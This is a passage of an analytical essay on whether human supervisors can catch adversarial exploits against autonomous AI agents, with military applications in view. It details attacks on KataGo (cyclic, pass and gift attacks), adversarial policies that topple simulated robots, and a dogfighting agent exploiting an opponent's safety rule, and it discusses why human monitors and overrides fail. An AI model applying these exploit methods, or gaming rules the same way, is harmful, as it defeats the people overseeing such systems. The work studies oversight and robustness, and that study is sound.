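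A supervisor might not need to understand the attack fully to stop it. Partway through its training, the adversary used a cruder method that beat strong versions of KataGo when they played without search, but the method was less successful against a weak, early version. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early version was more cautious. When it was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners often do, and some of them happened to save it. A supervisor who insisted on protecting every large group might therefore beat some exploits by accident. With a big lead, most of the unnecessary overrides would lose only a few points.

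Tseng and colleagues warn that this kind of protection is unstable. Beginners who rush to capture stones that are already dead may remove pieces that an adversary needs later. As they improve, they learn that such captures waste moves and stop making them, so improving could make them a weaker safeguard against this exploit.

### Reasons a watcher might miss it

Wu published KataGo in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its blind spots until their adversary did. If the flaw were as obvious as Pelrine suggests, one might expect a human player to have found it first.

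The usual explanation for why the exploit went undiscovered for years is that people rarely had a chance to see it. A comment under the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. The long delay therefore shows that people are bad at discovering the exploit, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would notice it as it happened. This is only partly reassuring for military supervisors, who may first see such a situation when an enemy sets it up.

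Early in the attack, a watcher would also see a weak opponent losing badly to a program that has beaten stronger players many times. The adversary plays poor moves from the start, and its bait looks like a dead group inside enemy territory. The score would give no reason to look more closely. Pelrine made his remark after studying the adversary's games, and the expert who analysed the decisive move already knew how the game ended.

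Some variants may be harder to understand than the original. Pelrine tried to reproduce one of the later cyclic attacks by hand against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which was using only 512 visits. It took him more than 20 attempts, and he succeeded when the final threat to the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. The computer adversary didn't seem to rely on that trick, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that its attack has subtleties they haven't identified. This suggests that even an expert with the game records may not see everything that makes an exploit work, though a supervisor might still catch the attack, since spotting one is easier than carrying one out.

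A more serious limitation is that the adversary trained against KataGo alone. Its training didn't reward it for hiding its ring from a person, since no person could intervene. When Wang and colleagues trained it against versions of KataGo that searched further ahead, it learnt to set traps that closed more moves before the capture. An adversary that also trained against a human supervisor might learn to avoid whatever that person noticed, so the Go games don't show how well people would spot an exploit designed to fool them too.

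### Exploits that turn on a single move

The cyclic attack gives a supervisor dozens of turns to catch it, but other exploits leave much less time. The pass attack, the first that Wang and colleagues found, gets KataGo to pass too early. The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few stones through the area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead.

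This works because of how computers score the game. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, explain that two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily. The automatic scoring rules leave those stones on the board unless their capture is guaranteed. They also award an empty area to a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour, so a few dead stones can deprive KataGo of most of its territory.

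Against KataGo without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games this way. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% every time. Its predicted margin of victory averaged about 135 points, when it was one move from losing by about 86. The attack was much weaker when KataGo used search, and it failed at 32 visits or more. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

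A supervisor on the loop can do nothing once the two passes have ended the game. A supervisor in the loop could refuse to approve KataGo's pass, but knowing ordinary Go well would make them less likely to refuse, because by human standards KataGo has already won. They would need to know the scoring rule and remember that it applied. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the flaw may have lasted for years because it didn't affect games with people.

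The gift attack, which Tseng and colleagues discovered, exploits a different rule, called superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Without it, two players could capture and recapture forever. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, though its success fell sharply when KataGo searched further.

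A supervisor who had never heard of superko could still have prevented this, because giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The remedy is to connect them to their neighbours. The fatal move is also KataGo's own, so a veto could block it, which is an advantage over the cyclic attack. But the supervisor could easily assume that the sacrifice had a purpose, because losing two stones looks minor in a game that KataGo appears to be winning, and strong programs often make moves that people don't understand.

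In one variant of the cyclic attack, KataGo's losing move looks like good play. The adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture and lures KataGo into building a ring held together by a shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two spaces. If the opponent plays in one space, the owner can keep the pairs connected by playing in the other. When the adversary finally threatens to cut a joint this way, KataGo connects, as players are taught to do. That move fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the entire ring on the next move. KataGo should instead have captured one of the exposed stones.

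Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained a version of KataGo against cyclic attacks. This adversary still beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits. A person watching would see the danger if they counted liberties, but would approve this move if they judged it by whether it looked solid.

### What a test of supervision would measure

The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Tseng and colleagues show that the attacks work, that people can often explain them afterwards, and that the correct replies are usually easy. Neither team had a person watching KataGo who could override its moves during an attack, so neither measured how often a supervisor would make the right reply in time.

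Researchers could run a useful experiment by recruiting players of different strengths to supervise a mix of attacked and ordinary games, without telling them which were which. Only some supervisors would know about cyclic attacks in advance. Some would approve each move, while others would watch and intervene. The researchers could also hide KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning from some supervisors, to learn whether seeing 99% discourages people from trusting their own judgment.

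The main result would be the share of attacks that supervisors stopped before the last move that could have saved the game. The experimenters should also record when each supervisor first became suspicious. Some supervisors might notice the ring but hesitate, while others might never see it, and better training might help one group more than the other. The experimenters would also need to test exploits that none of the supervisors had seen, since a military can't brief its crews on a trick it hasn't discovered.

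False overrides matter just as much, and more when attacks are rare. Suppose KataGo plays 1,000 games, an adversary attacks in 50 of them, and KataGo would lose all 50 by itself. A supervisor saves 40 of those games but wrongly overrides KataGo in others, losing one in every 100 ordinary games that it would have won. That is about ten losses, so the net gain is about 30 games. If the adversary attacks in only five games, the same supervisor saves four and still loses about ten, so KataGo would do better alone.

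The experiment would also need a current version of KataGo. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they didn't test the larger, stronger networks that the project was starting to release at the time. Their win rates don't show how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026. Testers would first have to train a new adversary, because retrained versions of KataGo had already become much better at resisting the old adversaries. The gift adversary, for example, won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 version at 512 visits.

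## Do human-machine teams in chess and Go beat the machine alone?

Nobody supervised KataGo while it was under attack, but chess players have teamed up with programs for decades. In chess, a person and a program who choose moves together are called a "centaur", after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse. For a few years such teams seem to have been the strongest players in the world, and defence officials took them as a model for combat. More recent evidence is less favourable to the human's contribution, but nearly all of it concerns average playing strength rather than whether a person can veto a program's rare, gross errors.

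### How centaur chess became a military argument

After losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov developed "advanced chess", in which each player consults a program during the game. Eight "freestyle" tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that humans, programs and centaurs (human-machine teams) could all enter, and that a centaur consistently came first even though programs were already stronger than any human.

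The most famous result came in 2005, when two amateur chess players with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their computers to analyze positions deeply. He concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and could also beat a strong player with a computer and a worse process. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) calls this "Kasparov's Law".

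By then the idea had reached the Pentagon. In a November 2015 speech, Robert Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, presented human-machine teaming as a core part of the "third offset strategy", a plan to keep America's technological lead over its rivals. Within days, Scharre wrote in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) that hybrid teams were the best in chess and would be the best in combat too. The note cited no games, and the last freestyle tournament had taken place seven years earlier.

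Centaur chess also tests only part of what Scharre wanted from human-machine teams. It can show whether a team plays better than a machine alone, but in his main military example, C-RAM, the operator is there to block bad shots, not to improve the gun's aim.

Phillips-Levine and colleagues used Kasparov's Law to argue for better training. They wrote that operators who don't know a machine's limits will trust it too little or too much. One of their examples is a system that takes over an F-16's controls when the jet is about to hit the ground. Early versions sometimes pulled up for no reason, so many pilots switched the system off. Even as it became more reliable, their distrust kept them from using something that could save their lives. In a programme to automate parts of air combat, one pilot disabled the AI agent before it could perform. Phillips-Levine and colleagues recommend that the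 military be prepared to remove operators who keep overriding AI without cause.

This is sensible advice about false overrides, but some of the essay's other advice would leave crews vulnerable to exploits. According to the essay, crews need less training in a machine's behaviour once the machine has proved itself, and should trust it when time is short. KataGo had proved itself for years before anyone found the cyclic attack. A crew that had learnt only to trust a proven weapon would be poorly prepared when an enemy found a weakness in it. The amateurs of 2005, by contrast, won because they knew their programs well.

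### Were the freestyle teams really stronger?

Tournament victories don't show how much the people contributed, since a winning team may also have had faster computers or better software. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined the moves instead. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances of at least 100 moves each from the eight tournaments with a similar number by engines (chess programs) playing alone in the same years. About half of the engine performances came from international computer competitions and the rest from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines.

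Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate every move. When players were ranked by how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, freestyle entrants took eight of the top ten places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On measures based on average error, meaning how much worse a player's moves were than Stockfish's choices, freestyle entrants came out slightly behind, mainly because the engines in the CEGT matches did so well. Those engines also had more thinking time than most freestyle players.

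An earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka 3 to judge moves. Many freestyle teams had consulted older versions of Rybka, which could have biased the results in their favour, so Regan switched to Stockfish. Only a distant ancestor of Stockfish existed at the time of the tournaments. Some bias may remain, because a team that compares several engines will tend to play moves the engines agree on, and so may match Stockfish more often without playing better. The freestyle figures may also include some programs that entered alone.

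The study therefore supports the modest claim that freestyle teams were at least competitive with the best engines of 2005 to 2008. It is less useful for judging whether people caught rare disasters, because Regan left out positions in which one side was ahead by more than the equivalent of three pawns. That is reasonable when measuring ordinary skill, but KataGo lost to the cyclic attack when it seemed to be winning easily, and a similar failure in chess could occur in the positions he excluded.

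### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, so its world championship is in effect a contest between human-machine teams. If the people on these teams still contributed much, those who contributed most should sometimes beat the others.

Human-machine teams used to beat the machine alone, but later world champions in correspondence chess won fewer games. Marjan Šemrl won the 24th final with six wins and ten draws (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final*), and Aleksandr Dronov won the 29th with three wins and 13 draws (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*). Jon Edwards won the 32nd with two wins, and he attributes one of them to a clerical error (*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards, 2023).

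The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, and ten players shared the title. All ten wins resulted from Dronov's sudden death during the tournament (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players. A year later, Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reported that 54% of its games (about 57 of 105) had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" The remaining games could still produce a winner, especially if the hardest-fought ones take longest.

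Edwards describes how a hard-working person used to be able to recognise an engine's mistakes. In one game, a respected opening book and the engines of the time favoured castling on move 21 because it left White a pawn ahead. But Black could set up a permanent blockade, which made the extra pawn worthless. Edwards played a rook move instead and reached an endgame he could win.

He says that this kind of research stopped producing wins when neural-network engines arrived. In the 32nd final he tried to force an enemy pawn forward step by step until the defence collapsed, a plan too long for the engines to calculate. The second of the plan's four steps took him 37 moves. The third would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and chess rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game was drawn.

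By 2023 Scharre had changed his mind about chess. In the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, he said that engines had become so good that "the human does not add any value in chess" and just gets in the way. He described Kasparov's newer "shepherd" model, in which a person chooses the right AI system for a job rather than working alongside it.

The correspondence results fit the claim that people add little, but they don't prove that people add nothing. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, a better player may have no way to show it. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments and describes a trial of a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw. Starting positions also affect how many games are drawn. In the forum discussion *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), Harvey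 Williamson, who was playing in an event with openings like those used in engine tournaments, expected 99% of its games to have a winner. But if the openings favour one side, those wins may result more from the openings than from what the people contribute.

To measure what people contribute, organisers would have to pit human-machine teams against unaided engines on equal hardware. Few researchers have studied anything similar recently. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that human-AI collaboration was among the less explored subjects. They also warn that even if people play better with an AI's help, the team may not be better than the AI alone.

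The draws do count against the idea that people simply get in the way. A player who often replaced good engine moves with bad ones would lose, and in recent world finals almost nobody loses. People can evidently supervise a much stronger program without spoiling its play when they have days to check an idea with the engine before acting on it, but a soldier supervising a gun doesn't have that much time.

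### A centaur made of two programs

A human centaur player forms an opinion about the best move and also decides whether to follow that opinion or the machine's. Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated centaurs with software, which let them separate these two jobs.

Maia, a program trained only on human games, stood in for the human. It played at the level of a strong amateur, just below master. Its partner, Leela, had learnt only by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead. When they disagreed on a move, a "manager" chose between their two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against versions of Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

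The researchers compared three main kinds of manager:

- **An expert.** A strong version of Stockfish evaluated the two proposed moves and picked the one it preferred.
- **A trained manager.** This neural network saw the position but not the proposed moves, so it had to learn which partner to trust in which situations. For each disagreement in the training games, the researchers played the game out both ways and used the results to teach it.
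- **A near-ideal chooser.** This program tried both moves against a copy of the actual opponent, let the better team member finish each game, and chose the move that led to the better result. No real manager could do this, because it requires knowing how the opponent will reply.

In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The average scores per game were:

| Player or team | Score |
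|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team with expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Team with expert manager, best result | 0.501 |
| Team with trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Team with near-ideal chooser | 0.799 |

All three managers made the team better than either member. Choosing between the members at random did not, so the gain came from knowing which member to follow rather than from variety alone.

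The expert was a surprisingly poor manager. At its deepest setting it would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself, but as a manager it never got the team above 0.501. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge". The expert evaluated each move as though it would play the rest of the game, but Maia and Leela had to follow up on the move and often couldn't.

A human supervisor could make the same mistake. At the fuel depot, an operator might turn the gun towards the slow drone and then hand back control, and the agent might then turn it towards the next fast decoy. The override would have been right if the operator had kept control, but it achieved nothing because the agent didn't infer why the operator had turned the gun.

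### What happens when the machine is much stronger

The researchers then repeated the experiment with three increasingly strong versions of Leela. They kept Maia the same and strengthened the opponent so that Leela alone always scored about half. This setup is closer to the position of a soldier supervising an agent that is better at fighting.

In the least uneven team, both real managers still improved on Leela alone, and the expert did better than the trained manager. In the two more uneven teams, neither helped. The near-ideal chooser made considerable gains even in the most uneven team. It rarely chose Maia's move, which suggests that the weaker member's valuable contributions were few but mattered a great deal.

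A human overseer who is much weaker than the agent can still be useful, because the human is sometimes right when the agent is wrong. But those moments are hard to recognise. The expert manager was far stronger than Maia and still couldn't pick out enough of Maia's good moves to help the team. A human supervisor has to both form an opinion and judge when to act on it, with no stronger expert to consult.

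It is hard to benefit from the rare cases where a person is right and the agent is wrong. Suppose they disagree 100 times and the person is right in only five. A manager who judges 80% of disagreements correctly will follow the person in four of those five, but also in 19 of the 95 cases where the agent was right. For the overrides to help overall, the average good one has to gain almost five times as much as the average bad one loses. That probably doesn't happen in an ordinary chess game, but it easily does if each good override saves a depot and each bad one wastes a few rounds of ammunition.

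The experiment may understate how well supervisors can do, for a related reason. The expert followed Maia whenever it rated Maia's move even slightly higher, and it chose at random when it had no preference. A sensible supervisor would leave a stronger agent alone in both cases and intervene only when the agent seemed to be making a serious mistake. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test such a manager. However, the near-ideal chooser's score overstates what any real supervisor could achieve, because the chooser could see how the opponent would respond.

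### Does a supervisor need to be an expert?

The trained manager beat the expert in the even team without seeing the proposed moves, so knowing where each partner tends to go wrong can matter more than being the best judge of moves. This is a more precise form of Kasparov's Law. Shoresh and Loewenstein also cite Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022), who found that players' results in human tournaments didn't correspond to how well they did as centaurs. A supervisor who can't shoot as well as an autonomous weapon might therefore still be good at knowing when to distrust it.

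But the researchers conclude that judging between partners takes at least some knowledge of chess, and they suspect that a centaur player with none would fail. When they examined the trained manager, they found that it paid more attention to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones, although nobody had taught it how pieces move.

It would also be hard to turn the manager's knowledge into a checklist. The researchers looked at 15 features that a chess player would understand, such as how many pieces each side had left and how freely the king could move. No single feature explained much of the manager's choices. A manager limited to a weighted sum of such features always chose the same partner, which made it useless. A deep network using the same features did improve the team, but people can't easily read its reasoning. Crews may therefore struggle to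 learn an agent's weaknesses as a short list of rules, at least when the weaknesses are as subtle as Leela's and not as easy to describe as the cyclic attack.

No real people took part in these experiments. Maia imitates typical human moves, but it can't become suspicious, ask for more time or remember an earlier trick. The trained managers also learnt about one pair of partners facing one opponent, and what they learnt could become out of date if an enemy changed tactics.

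### Average strength and rare vetoes

An experiment like this could easily fail to detect the benefit of a good veto. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous blunder in one game out of 1,000 and a supervisor catches it. The team's average score rises by at most 0.001, too little to notice because chance alone typically moves the average over 1,000 games by 0.01 or more. A supervisor who makes no measurable difference in a chess tournament could therefore still prevent a rare but disastrous failure.

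An opponent who knows about the blunder can provoke it in every game. The same supervisor might then save hundreds of games, or none if the opponent has chosen a trick that people also miss. Average results against ordinary opponents don't show which will happen. Strong chess programs have such weaknesses too. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention collections of odd problems that people can solve by reasoning but superhuman programs fail.

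Correspondence chess somewhat resembles a test under attack. Players have months to study their opponents' past games and look for positions that engines misjudge, as Edwards did before neural-network engines arrived. If exploits against modern engines were easy to find, we might expect someone to have used one to win a recent world final. But every engine in these tournaments has a human supervisor, so the draws may mean that exploits are rare, that supervisors stop them, or both. Entering an unaided engine in the same event would help to separate these explanations.

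Go also has a well-known human-machine game, but it provides little evidence about supervision. In May 2017, at an event in Wuzhen, China, the professionals Gu Li and Lian Xiao each partnered with a copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo and alternated moves with it. At one point Gu's AlphaGo proposed resigning. Gu refused, and his side lost. Refusing was a kind of override, and the program's judgment of the position turned out to be right. But both sides had AlphaGo, neither professional could veto its moves, and no one was trying to exploit it.

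The chess evidence therefore undermines Scharre's 2015 prediction more than his case for a fail-safe. If engines no longer need people to play well, combat agents may one day not need them to fight well. The Go attacks are better evidence of whether a person can stop such an agent from falling into a trap than drawn chess games are.

### Who ends up in charge?

Even a person who could recognise a trap might stop trying to overrule the machine. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argue that in many future teams the machine will direct the people. They compare such a team to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. They say AI is already good at many tasks that require thinking, while robots still struggle with mud, stairs and loading ammunition. It may therefore be easier to replace the officer than the soldier. In Amazon's warehouses, software already chooses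 which item to fetch and locates it, and a person fetches it.

A military minotaur could be a gun crew that hauls and loads shells while a computer picks the targets, or an infantry squad whose headsets mark threats. At first the AI only advises. But once it is usually right, a soldier who ignores the advice puts the whole squad at risk, so Sparrow and Henschke expect the advice to take on the force of an order.

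This could happen even if the override button remains, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, may make people reluctant to press it. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM and the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, are already minotaurs in this sense. That would make C-RAM a poor example for Scharre, who uses it as a model centaur. But Sparrow and Henschke give no figures on how often C-RAM operators reject a target, and a low rejection rate wouldn't settle the matter, because it could mean either that operators approve everything or that the system seldom proposes a bad shot.

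Their argument is strongest for average performance. If the AI is better in ordinary fights, deferring to it saves lives. But a crew used to deferring will also defer when an enemy uses an exploit and the AI is badly wrong, which benefits the enemy. Sparrow said in the U.S. Army War College podcast that "it will be a brave human being that overrides the machine".

Scharre called the minotaur a good concern to raise, since presumably nobody wants that outcome, but answered that people still choose how to use the technology. He said people should hand over tasks such as driving, where only accuracy and reliability matter, once machines do them better. Other tasks may call for human judgment even if a machine could do them, and he suggested that decisions about the use of force are the essence of the military profession. He also said that war is more complicated than chess or Go and gives an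 adversary more room for tricks. But he admitted that a country that keeps people in charge could lose everything if doing so makes it lose battles.

That reply explains why a person should be responsible for the use of force, but it doesn't show that the person could detect an exploit or tell a gun's good decisions from its bad ones. Sparrow also argued that people lose skills they don't use, and he doubted that human generals would stay capable of taking over if machines fought all the real wars. The same could happen to a gunner who watches the agent do well in ninety-nine attacks out of a hundred and is supposed to step in on the other one.

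## Is there time to intervene, and will the order get through?

A gunner who recognises a trap and is willing to overrule the machine still needs enough time to do it. Researchers have measured how long parts of an override take, mostly in non-military settings. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much time the gunner has to intervene.

### A time budget for one override

Before a supervisor can intervene, the evidence has to reach a screen. A sailor watching the ship's own radar sees it almost at once. A drone's pictures sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, arrive roughly a quarter of a second late, and the operator's order takes as long to get back. With processing, the round trip takes more than 0.6 seconds.

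People are much slower than the signal. Some measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to respond to the request and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. A review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, gives a lower average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

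The satellite delay plus the seven seconds those drivers needed comes to nearly eight seconds. But the drivers had an alarm, and an exploited agent may give no warning, as when KataGo's win estimate stayed at 99%. Two cases described earlier suggest how long trained crews need to work out what is wrong. The F-15E crew over Kosovo took nine seconds from seeing the church steeple to steering the bomb away. The pilots of Flight 447 took 11 seconds just to identify that they had lost their airspeed readings. An override without an alarm might therefore take 10 to 15 seconds, even when the fault is fairly easy to see.

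The weapon also takes time to respond. An order to cease fire can take effect almost immediately, but the gun at the invented fuel depot needed ten seconds to turn and hit the slow drone.

The time windows below are illustrations. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, crosses the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it takes two seconds. Two jets 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour meet in 1.1 seconds. A small drone flying at 30 metres per second covers its last 600 metres in 20 seconds. On the patrol, the enemy spends ten minutes luring an armed drone away from the road it is guarding.

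| Setting | Example window | Override after an alarm (about 8 seconds) | Override without an alarm (10 to 15 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in missile defence | 2 to 7 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| Air combat, closest pass | About 1 second | Too late | Too late |
| Drone's final approach | 20 seconds | In time | In time, with 5 to 10 seconds to spare |
| Patrol | 10 minutes | In time | In time |

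The drone's case is riskier than average handover times suggest. The slowest handover in the driving experiment took more than 21 seconds from the moment the driver pressed the takeover button, so some supervisors would miss a 20-second window. In air combat, a watching pilot may have much longer to object to a bad turn that slowly gives the opponent a better position than to a mistake in a close pass.

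People still make decisions in missile defence. According to Task & Purpose, the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had "literal seconds" to detect a missile and decide how to engage it. They had to answer familiar questions, such as whether the missile was coming towards them. Working out that an enemy has found a new way to fool the ship's software is harder, and the crew would have no more time to do it. If the gun needs approval for each shot, a crew that runs out of time may lose the ship.

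### Fighters that fall over untouched

The attacks on Go programs followed one that took much less time to train. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learnt to compete by playing each other for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for only 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so seeing the adversary had made it fall. But when the runner couldn't see a normal blocker, that blocker won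 78% of games, up from 47%.

Gleave and colleagues don't report how long the bouts lasted, but a runner that has lost its balance hits the ground in about a second, so a supervisor who waited for the first wobble would be too late. The adversary's collapse comes earlier and is obvious, but it makes the adversary look as if it has already lost. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so a supervisor used to ordinary failures would expect the runner to win easily.

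A supervisor could do better between bouts by withdrawing the runner after two or three falls, even if they can't explain them. This helps only if the robot's owner can tolerate the first few losses.

Retraining the runner cut the original adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but when the researchers trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, the new ones won at least as often as the original had before the retraining. They won by lying flat and tripping the runner, a cruder trick that a supervisor would find easier to understand.

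Later researchers found exploits in which the attacker doesn't take part in the fight. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders to disrupt other agents through the space they shared. On four maps of the combat game StarCraft II, the bystanders reduced the victims' win rates by 87 to 96%. In simulated driving, the reductions were 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. The attack worked more easily when there were more bystanders or the victim's task was harder, and the existing defences the team tried did not stop it. A supervisor watching only the enemy would miss the bystanders, and might have only seconds to notice them.

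Simulated air combat has shown related weaknesses. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) tested a dogfighting agent from 400 random starting positions against opponents with eight combinations of tactics. The agent came out ahead against all of them, but did much worse against some than others. It had also learnt to exploit a rule that stopped its opponent from flying too low. An enemy could exploit a predictable safety mechanism on a real aircraft in the same way.

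Engineers can use artificial attacks to make a robot more robust before an enemy finds its weaknesses. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes training humanoid robots against sensor and movement errors that a program adds at a few critical moments, because a robot is much more vulnerable at some moments than at others. An opponent who learns when a robot is most vulnerable can wait for such a moment, and the supervisor may get no useful warning.

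### What the pilots aboard the X-62A could stop

The US Air Force has let AI combat agents fly a real fighter, the X-62A VISTA, with people on board who could switch them off. The aircraft is a heavily modified two-seat F-16, and the flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme run with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to DARPA (2023), three companies and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory supplied the algorithms for the early flights, and a safety pilot was aboard to take control if anything went wrong.

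Before those flights, AI agents had won all five simulated dogfights against human pilots, but nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, according to Defense News (2024). Two pilots sat in the X-62A, monitored its systems and switched between agents, but never had to take over the flying. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, confirms that the pilots could disengage the AI independently and did not use the safety switch during the dogfights.

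Accounts differ on how many flights this covers. Defense News reports 21 from December 2022 to September 2023, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports 21 before the dogfights began. Either way, the sample is small. If each flight carried the same independent risk, 21 flights without a takeover would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a takeover being needed on up to about 13% of flights.

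The aircraft also had a safeguard faster than its pilots. The Air Current reports that a system from the 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that things "still look like they're going bad initially" after this happens, and then slowly improve. So the safety pilot takes over a jet that the software has already begun to stabilise. The pilots reportedly never used their own switch, but that doesn't show how often the automatic system disengaged the experimental controls.

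Test planners also give the pilot time to intervene. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for flight-testing a neural network, calls the human pilot the "last line of safety". The planners keep the aircraft far enough apart for a pilot in either one to recover after the test breaks a safety limit. They also plan every scenario in advance and try it in simulation first, but an enemy would not keep that distance or follow the plan.

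In 2025 the test pilot school used the X-62A to practise evading simulated missiles. Aerospace America describes about half a dozen flights that autumn, in which the crew took over once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded safety limits. Some of the agents' moves were strange to the pilots. One turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A pilot who overrode every unfamiliar move would have made false overrides, and with a missile approaching there would have been no time to ask what the agent was doing.

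The agents gained more responsibility in April 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that they intercepted a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, using a live infrared sensor. The AI locked onto the targets itself, which people had done in the earlier dogfights. More elaborate tests are due to resume in early 2027. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying a modified standard F-16, in which the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far anyone can trust it in war.

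None of these accounts describes anyone searching for the agent's blind spots and trying to exploit them. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the X-62A's testing did not include contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. The human pilot who opposed the agent in the dogfights flew by agreed rules and had not trained for a million games against a frozen copy of it. The live sensor added in 2026 makes the tests more realistic but also gives a future attacker a new input to deceive.

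The nearest thing to a deliberate attack was a test of a safety system. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five X-62A flights in which a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and where the jet could fly. Their software, Guardrails, kept the jet within every limit in 14 test scenarios. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the jet began a set recovery manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. While there is plenty of room to recover, it passes the pilot's commands through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, it mixes in more of the recovery manoeuvre, until at the limit it replaces the pilot's command completely.

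Software like this can intervene when there is only one second to act, which is too little time for a person. But it needs a model of the aircraft and a mathematical function that shows whether a limit is being respected. Engineers can write such a function for a minimum altitude, but it is much harder to write one that shows whether the AI is falling for an enemy's trick. The X-62A tests therefore give good evidence that pilots and software can prevent an AI from crashing a jet, but hardly any about whether they can prevent an enemy from tricking it.

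### The argument that speed defeats oversight

Even if one person can override one jet, a war with thousands of autonomous machines might produce more decisions than people can handle. Hill and Gerras, professors at the U.S. Army War College, make this argument in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay probably from 2024, since it treats a November 2023 speech as current policy. The title refers to an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they eat some of the chocolates and hide others in their clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

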